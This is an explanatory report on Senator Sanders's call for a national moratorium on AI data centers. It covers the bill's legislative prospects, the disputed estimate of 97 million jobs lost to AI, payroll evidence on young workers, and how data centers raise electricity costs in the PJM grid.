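# Bernie Sanders's warning of an AI "tsunami" and his call for a moratorium on data centers

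## What Sanders proposed, and why data centers are the target

On 20 February 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Ro Khanna of California held a town hall on artificial intelligence at Stanford University, attended by more than 1,000 people. Sanders said that Congress and the American people were "very unprepared for the tsunami that is coming". He repeated his call, first made in December 2025, for a national moratorium on the expansion of AI data centers, the buildings full of specialized computers on which companies train and run AI models. According to Gambino in *‘Slow this thing down’*, the moratorium was meant to "slow down the revolution and protect workers" while policymakers catch up. Sanders put the demand into a bill in March 2026, and a group of House Democrats was still urging Congress to pass it on 17 November, according to the Times Republican's *Some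 US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). As of December 2026, no national moratorium is law.

Sanders is an independent who sits with the Democrats. In 2025 and 2026 he was the ranking member (the senior minority-party member) of the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (the HELP Committee), which gave him a platform on work and wages. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, expects Sanders to chair the committee from January, which would let him call hearings.

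Khanna is a progressive Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, including Santa Clara, Sunnyvale and Cupertino. San José Spotlight (2026) reported Khanna's estimate that companies in the district account for about a third of the value of the country's stock market. Khanna shares Sanders's worry about the wealth and power of technology billionaires but declined to support the moratorium.

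### What an AI data center does

A data center is a building that mainly houses computers for storing, processing and sending data. The United States has more than 5,000 of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Cloud Computing* (2026), and many do ordinary work such as hosting websites, email and video. Ordinary centers rely on central processing units (CPUs), general-purpose chips suited to routine tasks done one after another. AI data centers rely on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, which do very large numbers of simple calculations at once. One site may hold tens of thousands of these chips.

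Companies use these chips to train AI models and to run them. A model begins as a huge set of adjustable numbers. During training, computers run data through the model, measure how far its output is from what it should have been, adjust the numbers slightly, and repeat this an enormous number of times. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question, is called inference. Training requires long periods of continuous calculation, while the amount of inference rises and falls with demand. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, assumes in its central case that training servers run at 80% of their maximum on average and that inference servers will run at 20% in 2030.

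Compute is the amount of calculation available for training AI models or running them (inference). AI developers want more of it partly because of scaling laws, the observed pattern that certain models improve as their size, training data and training compute all grow. Inference adds to the demand. A single chatbot reply uses very little energy. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that an average American household would have to send over 400 messages a day to add 1% to its daily energy use. But there are a great many users, and AI agents, which work through long tasks with little supervision, use substantially more energy than chatbots.

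AI data centers need electricity both to run their chips and to cool them. An advanced GPU can draw up to 1,000 watts at full load, about four times as much as a typical data-center CPU. All of that electricity becomes heat, which has to be removed to keep the chips from overheating. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026) reports that computing equipment takes roughly half of the electricity in data centers generally, and cooling about 40%. Large AI data centers seem to use a smaller share for cooling. Epoch AI estimates that their total power is only 20% to 50% above what the computing equipment draws, which would leave between a sixth and a third of the total for cooling and everything else.

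The power supply limits how much computing a site can do, so people in the industry describe a data center's size in units of power. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts. The Congressional Research Service calculates that a center running constantly at 100 MW uses about as much electricity as 80,000 average American households. At the same rate, a 1 GW campus would use about as much as 800,000 households, and some projects have already passed that size.

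### How large the industry is

U.S. data centers used 192 terawatt-hours (192 million megawatt-hours) of electricity in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's total, according to Smith and colleagues. *Powering Intelligence 2026*, a report by the research institute EPRI, gives a similar share of 4% to 5%.

Figures in gigawatts are less clear, because analysts use the unit to measure different things. Using 192 terawatt-hours in a year means drawing about 22 GW on average. But operators request far more grid capacity than their data centers use on average, to allow for backup and maintenance. Smith and colleagues assume that data centers use half of the requested capacity, and their figures imply grid connections of around 44 GW in 2024. Goldman Sachs estimated in May 2026 that power demand from US data centers was 31 GW in 2025 and would reach 41 GW in 2026 and 66 GW in 2027.

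S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) gives a much higher figure of 64.4 GW of grid power for 2025, including cryptocurrency mining. If the sites drew that much around the clock, they would use about 560 terawatt-hours a year, nearly three times the Berkeley figure for 2024. The S&P figure looks more like a measure of what the grid is ready to supply than of what the centers consume. Goldman's 41 GW is probably the most useful single current figure, though it is a forecast and official consumption statistics are incomplete.

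These totals cover all data centers, but a moratorium on AI data centers would apply to only some of them. Nobody publishes figures that cleanly separate the two. Smith and colleagues estimate that in 2024 about 4.2 million of the 30.9 million servers in US data centers contained AI chips or similar accelerators. These servers draw much more power than ordinary ones, so their share of the electricity was larger than their share of the machines. The 99 large AI sites that Epoch AI tracks, most of them in the United States, have a combined 15.7 GW of power for computing, not counting cooling.

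AI accounts for most of the growth, and the forecasts are steep. In the Berkeley study's central case, data centers use 11.8% of US electricity in 2030, within a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. Such forecasts depend on how many planned buildings open, and Lawson and colleagues cite an estimate that only 50% to 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next year or two will be ready on time. Past spending is easier to measure. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US gross domestic product in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share.

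### Why act on buildings

It is difficult to slow AI down by regulating the software directly. A trained model is a set of files, which its owner can copy to another city in hours. The ideas behind it spread through papers and through employees who change jobs. An inspector standing outside an office cannot tell whether the people inside are training a more capable model.

A data center is a much easier target for regulation. It occupies a known piece of land, draws as much power as a town, and can be seen by outsiders while it is being built. Epoch AI tracks construction through satellite images and permit records, and by September 2026 it had covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute at 86 sites. Because so much compute is in so few places, a rule about buildings would reach a large part of the industry without the government having to read anyone's code.

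Data centers are also slow to build, although the time depends on where you start counting. The largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) puts the whole development at 5.3 years for the biggest cloud companies and 8.4 years for other developers. Most of that gap comes from the preparation before construction, which takes the cloud companies 3 years and other developers 5.7. A law could therefore stop a project years before it produces any compute. Power plants and transmission lines typically take several years longer to build than the data centers that need them, so a lack of electricity already delays some projects.

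Developers also need permission to build. State and local authorities control most decisions about land use and construction, and a utility has to check whether the grid can carry the new load at peak hours before it connects a large customer. Federal permits are needed only in particular cases, such as a power plant on federal land. A city council can therefore refuse or delay a data center under its existing powers. Congress has no comparable permit to withhold, so a national halt would require a new statute.

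The Congressional Research Service, which gives Congress nonpartisan analysis, also lists "leveraging data centers to pace AI development" among the options open to lawmakers and gives Sanders's bill as the example. His office's announcement of the bill, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, describes a "reasonable pause to the development of AI", which goes well beyond a pause in construction. The approach depends on compute remaining a bottleneck. If developers can get much better models out of the chips they already have, or rent capacity abroad, a halt to American construction slows them less.

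Data centers are also a target because of local complaints about electricity bills, water, noise and land, which don't depend on how capable the models become. Three days after Stanford, when Denver announced its own moratorium, Sanders endorsed those complaints in *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction* and added that the environmental impact was not the only concern. Combining local complaints with worries about AI makes for a broad coalition, though its members could disagree about when the halt should end. A data center that paid for its own power plant might satisfy a resident worried about electricity bills, but someone worried about the speed of AI would still object to it, perhaps more strongly if it opened sooner.

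### What a moratorium is, and how one becomes law

A moratorium is a legal halt to an activity that, unlike a ban, lasts only for a fixed period or until stated conditions are met. The harder the conditions are to meet, the longer the halt is likely to last. At Stanford, Sanders described a halt that would last until political leaders and the public better understood the long-term effects of AI. His bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), is stricter. Construction could not resume until Congress passed further laws on AI safety, jobs and the effects of data centers, and one of those laws expressly ended the moratorium.

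A bill must pass both the Senate and the House of Representatives in identical form, so supporters often introduce matching versions in the two chambers. Sanders introduced S. 4214 in the Senate on 25 March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York led the House version, H.R. 9442, introduced on 24 June. Other members can cosponsor a bill, which has no legal effect but shows who supports it. The House cosponsors include Democrats Jim McGovern of Massachusetts and Rashida Tlaib of Michigan.

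Each chamber then refers the bill to a committee that handles its subject, and most bills go no further. The committee's chair, who comes from the majority party, largely decides whether the bill gets a hearing and a vote. S. 4214 went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, so Sanders could hold hearings on AI and jobs in the HELP Committee but could not bring his own moratorium to a vote there. The House sent the bill to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and to Foreign Affairs, the latter presumably because the bill would restrict exports of computer chips. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a public record of the bill's progress, listed no further action in either chamber as of August.

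A bill that leaves committee needs a simple majority to pass each chamber. In the Senate, however, opponents can prolong debate indefinitely, and ending it usually takes 60 of the 100 senators. A majority party with fewer than 60 seats therefore needs votes from the other side. A special procedure lets budget measures pass without 60 votes, but it excludes provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, so a halt to private construction would be hard to include.

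If both chambers pass the bill, President Trump can veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. His administration has promoted the expansion of data centers, so a veto would be likely even after the Democratic victories of November 2026. The bill will also lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters of the moratorium would then have to reintroduce it.

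## October 2025: the report on 100 million jobs, and what employment data show

Sanders's argument for a halt grew out of a warning about jobs. On 6 October 2025, two months before he first called for a moratorium, the Senate HELP Committee minority staff, who work for Sanders, published *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025). They warned that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years (their figure was 97 million). They estimated that 47% of truck drivers, 64% of accountants and 89% of fast food and counter workers would lose their jobs. Sanders was still using these numbers on the Senate floor that December (Congressional Record, 2025).

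### How the staff reached 97 million

The staff started from O*NET, a database sponsored by the Department of Labor that lists the tasks people do in each occupation. They took 15,638 detailed tasks from it, covering 774 occupations with about 20 tasks each. Of these, 11,905 were core tasks and the rest were supplemental.

The staff then asked GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, what AI technology could do with each task in the next ten years. The model chose from four answers: AI could not automate the task, could automate it with a human in the loop, could automate part of it, or could automate all of it. The staff counted automated machines as well as software, which helps explain why fast food workers and freight handlers rank so high in a report about AI.

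Next, the staff combined the answers into one score per occupation, giving core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. They converted each score into a percentage of workers displaced, multiplied that by the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2023 employment figure for the occupation, and added up the results.

The estimated loss for accountants and auditors in the report's table is 64%, or 992,214 jobs, which implies a workforce of about 1.55 million. The estimate is an official employment count multiplied by 64%, so its accuracy depends on that percentage.

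Outsiders cannot check that percentage, because the staff published neither the prompt nor the rule for turning scores into displaced workers. Different rules can turn the same scores into very different estimates of job losses. For example, the model might rate two of an occupation's ten core tasks as fully automatable, four as partly automatable, three as automatable with a human in the loop, and one as not automatable. If those ratings earn 1, two-thirds, one-third and 0 points, the occupation loses 57% of its jobs. If only full automation counts, it loses 20%.

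The table also seems to count some workers twice. It lists home health aides (1,574,601 jobs, or 40%) and personal care aides (973,098 jobs, or 25%) separately, yet both lines imply a workforce of about 3.9 million. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes one combined total for the two occupations, so the staff probably used that total twice. This would inflate the result by 1 million to 1.6 million jobs, a small share of the 97 million total.

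The staff wrote that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and presented the estimate as one possible future, in which companies push aggressively to replace workers. The announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, gave the figure as "up to 97 million jobs", which makes it sound like the top of a range, although the staff did not calculate one.

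### What the staff recommended

Most of the report's remedies would share out the gains from automation or give workers more say over it. None would stop data centers or slow AI down. The staff proposed a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, and wanted large companies to give workers at least 20% of their stock and 45% of the seats on their boards. They also called for stronger unions, paid family leave, guaranteed pensions and a ban on stock buybacks. Another proposal would require employers to report layoffs caused by automation. Such reports would have helped settle some of the disputes below.

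The robot tax drew the most criticism. The staff described it as a direct excise tax on AI and automation technologies, with the revenue going to affected workers. They also wanted to end tax breaks that let companies write off equipment faster than it loses value, which they said would raise about $1.5 trillion over ten years. In *Senator Sanders’ AI Report Ignores the Data on AI and Inequality*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) objected that nobody has a workable definition of a robot. Factories use programmable controllers on lines where people still run the machines and check the output, so a tax on the controllers could hurt those workers too.

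Not all economists who dislike the robot tax reject the complaint behind it. In *AI and the American Workforce*, testimony to a HELP subcommittee, Palagashvili (2026) pointed out that the tax code lets businesses deduct the full cost of equipment immediately but caps comparable treatment of training at $5,250 per employee. Palagashvili, who works at the Mercatus Center, a research center that generally favors free markets, proposed more generous tax treatment of training without a new tax on machines.

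### From automated tasks to lost jobs

Job exposure is the extent to which AI could do the tasks of an occupation. The HELP staff in effect treated exposure as job loss by converting a score for tasks into a share of workers. The day after the report came out, the commentator James Pethokoukis (2025) objected in *Bernie Sanders' misguided AI jobs panic* that automating a task is not the same as eliminating a job.

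Several things affect whether automating tasks eliminates jobs. The employer has to decide that the technology is worth its price, and someone has to do the remaining tasks. If the work gets cheaper, customers may also buy more of it. Suppose AI took over 64% of accountants' working time. Each accountant could then handle about 2.8 times as much work (1 divided by 0.36), so employment would hold steady only if demand for accounting rose 2.8-fold, which is a very large increase. The staff skipped several steps in getting from tasks to jobs, but if the 64% were anywhere near right, many accountants would still have reason to worry.

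Displaced workers might also find jobs elsewhere. *Bernie Sanders' Worker Dystopia* (2025), from the technology think tank ITIF, accused the staff of the lump-of-labor fallacy, the idea that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. When automation makes goods cheaper, people spend the savings on other things, and other industries hire. The staff had outlined an answer, citing research by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that Juliet Schor also summarized in testimony to the HELP Committee. It found that for four decades after 1947, new kinds of work roughly made up for the jobs that automation displaced, but that since 1987 they have not. ITIF replied that technology has not directly created more jobs than it eliminated in any decade since 1850, and that this did not raise unemployment. The dispute is hard to settle from history because the staff fear that AI will also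 be able to do the new work.

Earlier forecasts of this kind have a poor record. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. According to ITIF, they ranked insurance underwriters most at risk, but employment in that occupation grew by 16.4% from 2013 to 2021. Rinehart says a small change of method reduced the 47% to 9%. This is a good reason to distrust precise percentages, but it is weaker evidence that the jobs are safe, because the AI systems of 2026 can do far more than the technology Frey and Osborne considered.

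Rinehart also compared the 100 million with ordinary turnover, though I don't think the comparison is fair. Between 4 million and 6 million American jobs end every month, or 480 million to 720 million in a decade, so the staff's number would be around 20% of the total or less.

 Most of those separations involve people leaving positions that someone else then fills, whereas the staff were predicting that the positions would disappear.

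Other critics objected to any use of a chatbot. Scherer, a fellow at the Open Markets Institute and a critic of the technology companies, argued in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse* that nobody should use language models to make public policy, and that Sanders was repeating the AI industry's own hype. The objection to chatbots goes too far, because a model can apply one standard to 15,638 tasks, which may help rank occupations by exposure. But GPT-4.1 had no special knowledge of what robots will cost in 2035 or how many restaurants will buy them, and the staff did not report checking its answers against human raters or a second model.

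The staff also collected statements from large companies and examples of their layoffs. Some of this evidence is direct, such as JPMorgan Chase telling investors that it expected headcount in its operations team to fall by about 10% over five years while the business grew. Other examples are weaker. The summary quotes UnitedHealth as expecting that "AI will direct over half of our calls", but the full sentence is about routing calls "to the best resource", which may well be a person. Walmart's 70,000 job cuts go back five years, to before ChatGPT existed. Scherer adds that some companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, a practice known as AI-washing.

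Even Fast Company's sympathetic article, *The US could lose 100 million jobs in the next 10 years* (2025), called the number "provocative and contestable". Sanders's office does not seem to have answered the critics directly. Sanders kept the figure and told the Senate in February 2026 that the report was "well-researched" (Congressional Record, 2026).

### The Stanford payroll study

In the same speech Sanders cited *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, a study of payroll records by three Stanford researchers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Their data came from ADP, which runs payroll for firms employing over 26 million Americans. They published a major revision in August 2026 (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), and the study now covers between 3.5 million and 5 million full-time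 employees a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026.

The Stanford researchers measured exposure by sorting occupations into five groups, using task ratings that GPT-4 had produced for an earlier study. The HELP staff had modeled their exercise on the same study, so both teams relied on a chatbot's ratings of tasks. But the Stanford researchers used the ratings only to sort occupations, and then counted the people on the payroll.

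Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Total employment in the age group fell by only 1.9%, and older workers in exposed occupations had no comparable shortfall.

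The 16% and 19% figures measure different things, so they don't show how much the decline grew. The 16% came from a statistical model that compared workers within the same firm, so that a struggling company would not distort the result. The 19% is a plain comparison of headcounts, and by that measure the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% just under a year later. The within-firm estimates also shifted when the researchers later changed how they processed the data.

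This gap arose mostly because firms hired fewer young people. Separations, which include layoffs and resignations, fell in both exposed and less exposed occupations. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where they mainly use it to complement their own work. Base pay hardly diverged, although the records exclude bonuses and stock.

### Is AI the cause?

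In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) wrote that they could not yet answer this question definitively. Sanders, however, told the Senate that AI was already making it harder for young graduates to find decent jobs.

Researchers can test the link by checking whether the gap remains after they account for other differences between occupations. The table compares employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations with growth in the least exposed fifth. It covers firms with records going back to 2018, so its starting figure differs slightly from the 19%.

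| What the researchers accounted for | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 | Yes |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | Yes |
| Working from home | −15.2 | Yes |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | Weakly |
| All three | −8.0 | No |

Education makes by far the largest difference. Exposed occupations employ many more graduates, so some of the gap could reflect other troubles in the graduate job market, such as schooling lost during the pandemic. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn in formal education, in which case accounting for degrees removes part of AI's effect. The researchers treat the two estimates as a range. They also found a gap among occupations that employ few graduates, which is hard to explain by a weak graduate market alone.

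Another problem is timing. Palagashvili cites work by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet showing that job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT and at about the time interest rates began to rise. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that higher rates were not a good explanation for a decline concentrated among entry-level workers. The August revision adds a longer history, in which exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed early in the pandemic, then fell back by about 30. Roughly 13 of those 30 points reversed the earlier gain, leaving 17 that need some other explanation.

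ADP's customers also include too many large firms and too few restaurants and shops to represent the whole economy. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the researchers found a gap of 2.2 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data. The results from the two sources were close for professional, information and financial services, and differed most for education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of the discrepancy.

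### What other studies found

Government records similar to payroll data give the Stanford result some independent support. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out* (2026) reports that Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau found a 12.4% decline in employment among 22- to 24-year-olds and attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy. Tucker's records identify industries but not occupations, so they cannot show which jobs within an industry disappeared.

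Results from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate, depend on which groups are compared. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chandar, one of the *Canaries* authors, that found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares young workers with older ones and finds a relative gap of roughly 12% to 13%. The number of young people in exposed jobs barely changed in that survey, and the gap arose mainly because other groups did better.

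Studies of companies that use AI have found less evidence of an effect on jobs. Palagashvili reports a national business survey in which more than 95% of AI-using firms saw no change in total employment. About 44% used AI to augment workers, 10% to replace tasks and 11% to create new ones. This is good evidence against mass layoffs up to mid-2026, but a firm that decided not to hire two graduates could also report no change. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found little effect on earnings or hours at workplaces that had adopted AI. The decline they did find was not concentrated where employers encouraged AI use, which counts against AI as its main cause.

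Some people missing from payrolls may be working for themselves. Palagashvili found that solo self-employment rose by 20% in the ten most exposed occupations between 2022–2023 and 2025, but barely changed in the ten least exposed. The figures do not separate people who chose to go independent from those who could not find a job.

### The executives' forecasts and the jobs data of late 2026

Sanders often supports his case by citing the people who build AI. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Jim Farley of Ford predicted that half of all white-collar jobs would disappear within a decade. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, predicted that most white-collar work would be fully automated within 12 to 18 months, a forecast Sanders quoted in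 February 2026. Elon Musk has said that AI and robots will replace all jobs, without giving a date.

These executives know more than most people about what their systems can do. But they also have products to sell and investors to impress, and no particular expertise in how quickly hospitals or insurers reorganize their work. Sanders conceded they might be exaggerating, but thought Congress should listen carefully anyway.

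The official data do not yet match these forecasts. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). Amodei's forecast period began in May 2026 and runs until 2030, and Suleyman's ends in 2027, so neither forecast has failed.

But the labor market was weak. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, and that revisions removed another 78,000 from the previous two months. Unemployment fell because people left the labor force, which had shrunk by 1 million in a year. Wages rose by 3%, less than inflation. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the weak hiring to interest rates and inflation. Meanwhile, investment in AI was helping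 to create manufacturing jobs.

Losing 97 million jobs in ten years would mean losing an average of about 800,000 a month. No losses on that scale were visible by late 2026. The Stanford researchers also found no economy-wide displacement. Total employment in their sample grew by 6% from November 2022, and by 4% even in the most exposed occupations. But the staff's forecast runs to 2035, so the losses could come late in that period.

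The evidence so far best supports a narrower warning that young people are finding it harder to enter occupations such as software development and customer service, and that AI is a plausible but unproven part of the reason. There is much less evidence about the manual and service jobs that dominate the HELP staff's table. Fast food workers top that table, with 3.3 million predicted losses. Whether they keep their jobs depends largely on robots and ordering machines, which the *Canaries* study was not designed to measure.

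## December 2025: the first call for a national halt, and the dispute over power and water

The October report proposed many remedies for job losses, but not a halt to construction. That idea came from environmental groups. Food & Water Watch, which campaigns on food, water and climate, called for a national moratorium on data centers the same month, and was probably the first national organization to do so. Mitch Jones, who directs the group's policy work, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that most people dismissed the idea without considering it.

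On 8 December 2025 more than 230 organizations repeated the demand in a letter to Congress, calling for a halt to the approval and construction of all new data centers until "adequate regulations" were in place. The signers named in Food & Water Watch's *230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025) include Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and Our Revolution, a political group that grew out of Sanders's 2016 presidential campaign.

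The letter, Food & Water Watch's *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025), lists five harms. According to the letter, if data centers tripled in five years, they would use as much electricity as about 30 million households and as much water as 18.5 million households. The groups also wrote that data centers got 56% of their electricity from fossil fuels and were the main reason electricity rates had risen by 21.3% between 2021 and 2024. The fifth harm was job losses, for which the groups relied on Dario Amodei's forecast about entry-level office work.

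### The video of 16 December

Shortly before the video, Sanders had raised some of the same complaints in *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*. He wrote that communities were fighting "soaring electric bills and the diversion of scarce water supplies". He cited a data center in Abilene, Texas, that would use as much electricity as 750,000 homes, and one in Louisiana that would use as much as 1.2 million homes.

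Sanders made a different argument in the video he posted on 16 December. *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (Davidson, 2025) reports that he was likely the first member of Congress to endorse a national moratorium, and that he did so without mentioning the climate. According to Tom's Hardware, the video's three points were who is pushing AI, what it will do to the working class, and what it is doing to children.

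On the first point, Sanders named Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg and other billionaires, and said they wanted "even more wealth, and even more power" (Wilkins, *Bernie Sanders Calls for Halt on Construction of New Data Centers*). He said they were not lying awake worrying about working families. This argument is about who should decide. It would still apply if AI turned out to be good for the economy, because the same few people would have decided for everyone else.

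For his second argument, Sanders quoted Musk's prediction that AI and robots would replace all jobs and Bill Gates's remark that people "won't be needed for most things", then asked how anyone would survive without wages.

Sanders also said that millions of children were becoming isolated and "getting their emotional support from AI", according to Common Dreams. The Guardian article had cited a Common Sense Media poll in which 72% of American teenagers said they had used AI for companionship, and more than half did so regularly. The poll supports the claim about use but does not show that chatbots cause the isolation. A construction halt would address the problem only indirectly, since the data centers that already run these chatbots would stay open.

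Sanders closed the video by promising to push for a moratorium "for a start", so that democracy could catch up (WCBM, 2025). Benzinga's *Bernie Sanders, Elon Musk Exchange Sharp Words* (2025) reports that he posted a separate warning about electricity bills the next day. Bowden's *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development* describes a television interview on 28 December in which Sanders mentioned bills again but spent more time on jobs and children. He was also more tentative about a moratorium in the interview, saying it was "probably" one way to slow things down.

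### First reactions

Few politicians wanted to go as far as Sanders. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote that Sanders would block data centers even where states wanted them and they generated their own power. "It's about stopping progress completely so China wins the AI race," Sacks added, according to Business Insider's *Bernie Sanders's AI data center pause isn't catching on in Congress yet* (2026). The first half of that quote is a fair reading of the video, whose three arguments did not depend on electricity, but the video did not express any wish for China to win.

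Republican Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, a frequent critic of AI companies, thought local voters should decide. Democratic Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii opposed a moratorium but agreed that the country was "sleepwalking past risks". Representative Mark Pocan of Wisconsin said Sanders was pointing out the right problems but that this Congress would not act on them. Rashida Tlaib endorsed the call outright, and Ilhan Omar of Minnesota called it a good idea. Ocasio-Cortez told Business Insider in January that she had not made up her mind, though she already blamed data centers for "uncontrollably jacking up people's energy costs".

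According to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026), most Democrats who were asked about the proposal at the time rejected it. Support then grew quickly. By March, supporters also included Representatives Maxwell Frost of Florida and Pramila Jayapal of Washington, according to Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. In June, more than 520 organizations signed a second letter, as Food & Water Watch reports in *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). It asked for a halt to new hyperscale data centers, the very largest ones, whereas the first letter had covered all new data centers.

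### How a data center can raise a household's bill

One way is through new grid equipment, because a large data center may need substations and high-voltage lines, and utilities usually recover the cost of shared lines from all their customers over several decades. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, found that customers in the PJM region will pay about $4.4 billion for data center connections approved in 2024, according to ZeroHedge (2025). PJM Interconnection runs the grid and wholesale electricity markets for about 67 million people in 13 Mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and Washington, D.C. The cost comes to roughly $66 a person before financing.

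Outsiders often can't tell who is paying. Contracts between utilities and data center developers are frequently confidential, according to a review of nearly 50 regulatory proceedings cited in *Letter on Data Centers and Rising Energy Bills* (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2025). Federal regulators have not settled the question either. In July 2026, consumer advocates from five states complained that a federal order on large customers in PJM left out who should pay for network upgrades, according to *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026).

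Data centers can also raise the wholesale price of electricity. Grid operators generally run the cheapest power plants first and add more expensive ones as demand rises, and the most expensive plant needed sets the price for all of them. In PJM, the average wholesale energy price rose by 50.4% in 2025, but Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) attributes 58.5% of that increase to fuel and similar costs. Monitoring Analytics is the independent monitor that checks whether PJM's markets are competitive, and it has produced the most detailed estimates of what data centers cost other customers.

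Those estimates concern a third route, the capacity auction. Some power plants run only on the hottest and coldest days and can't cover their costs by selling electricity alone. PJM therefore pays plants to be available, whether or not they run. It forecasts peak demand for a future year, adds a reserve, and buys enough capacity to cover the total. Owners offer their plants at a price. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and pays every accepted plant the price of the last offer it needs to reach that total. When spare plants are scarce, a small increase in demand can raise the price of all the capacity that PJM buys.

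In *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026) note that counting data centers in the demand forecast raised the cost to customers of the 2026/27 auction by 82.1%, but raised the amount of power capacity bought by only 0.7%.

### A worked example from PJM

The prices and total costs below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The last column uses the monitor's estimates, including those it gave to Utility Dive in July 2026. Each delivery year runs from June to May.

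| Delivery year | Price per MW per day | Total cost | Part due to data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | no estimate |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion |

For a household that needs PJM to secure 2.5 kilowatts (0.0025 MW) of capacity, the monthly cost was about $2 in 2024/25 (0.0025 × $28.92 × 30 days) and about $20 a year later, an increase of $18. *Real Solutions Rising Bills*, a campaign page by Consumers for Better Grid, puts the rise in June 2025 at $16 to $20 a month, so the assumed household seems fairly typical. Data centers accounted for 63% of the auction's cost, or about $13 of this household's $20.

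The monitor's figures for 2026 give a lower estimate. Data centers added $10.48 to the cost of each megawatt-hour through the capacity market from January to July, according to Utility Dive (2026). At that rate, a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $9.40 extra each month. This estimate is lower partly because it spreads the cost over all electricity sold, while households use a relatively large share of their electricity at peak times. An extra $9 to $13 a month is a reasonable estimate for a household whose supplier passes on the full cost, not counting any effect on energy prices or the cost of power lines.

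The last column of the table falls over time because of a cap on auction prices, not because data centers have become less important. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, negotiated the cap, which took effect with the 2026/27 auction and limits the cost that the monitor can attribute to anyone. Lahvis and colleagues report that data centers raised the cost of the 2027/28 auction by 65.5% under the cap and would have raised it by 283% without it. The July 2026 auction would have cleared at $554.72 without the cap, according to Techstrong IT.

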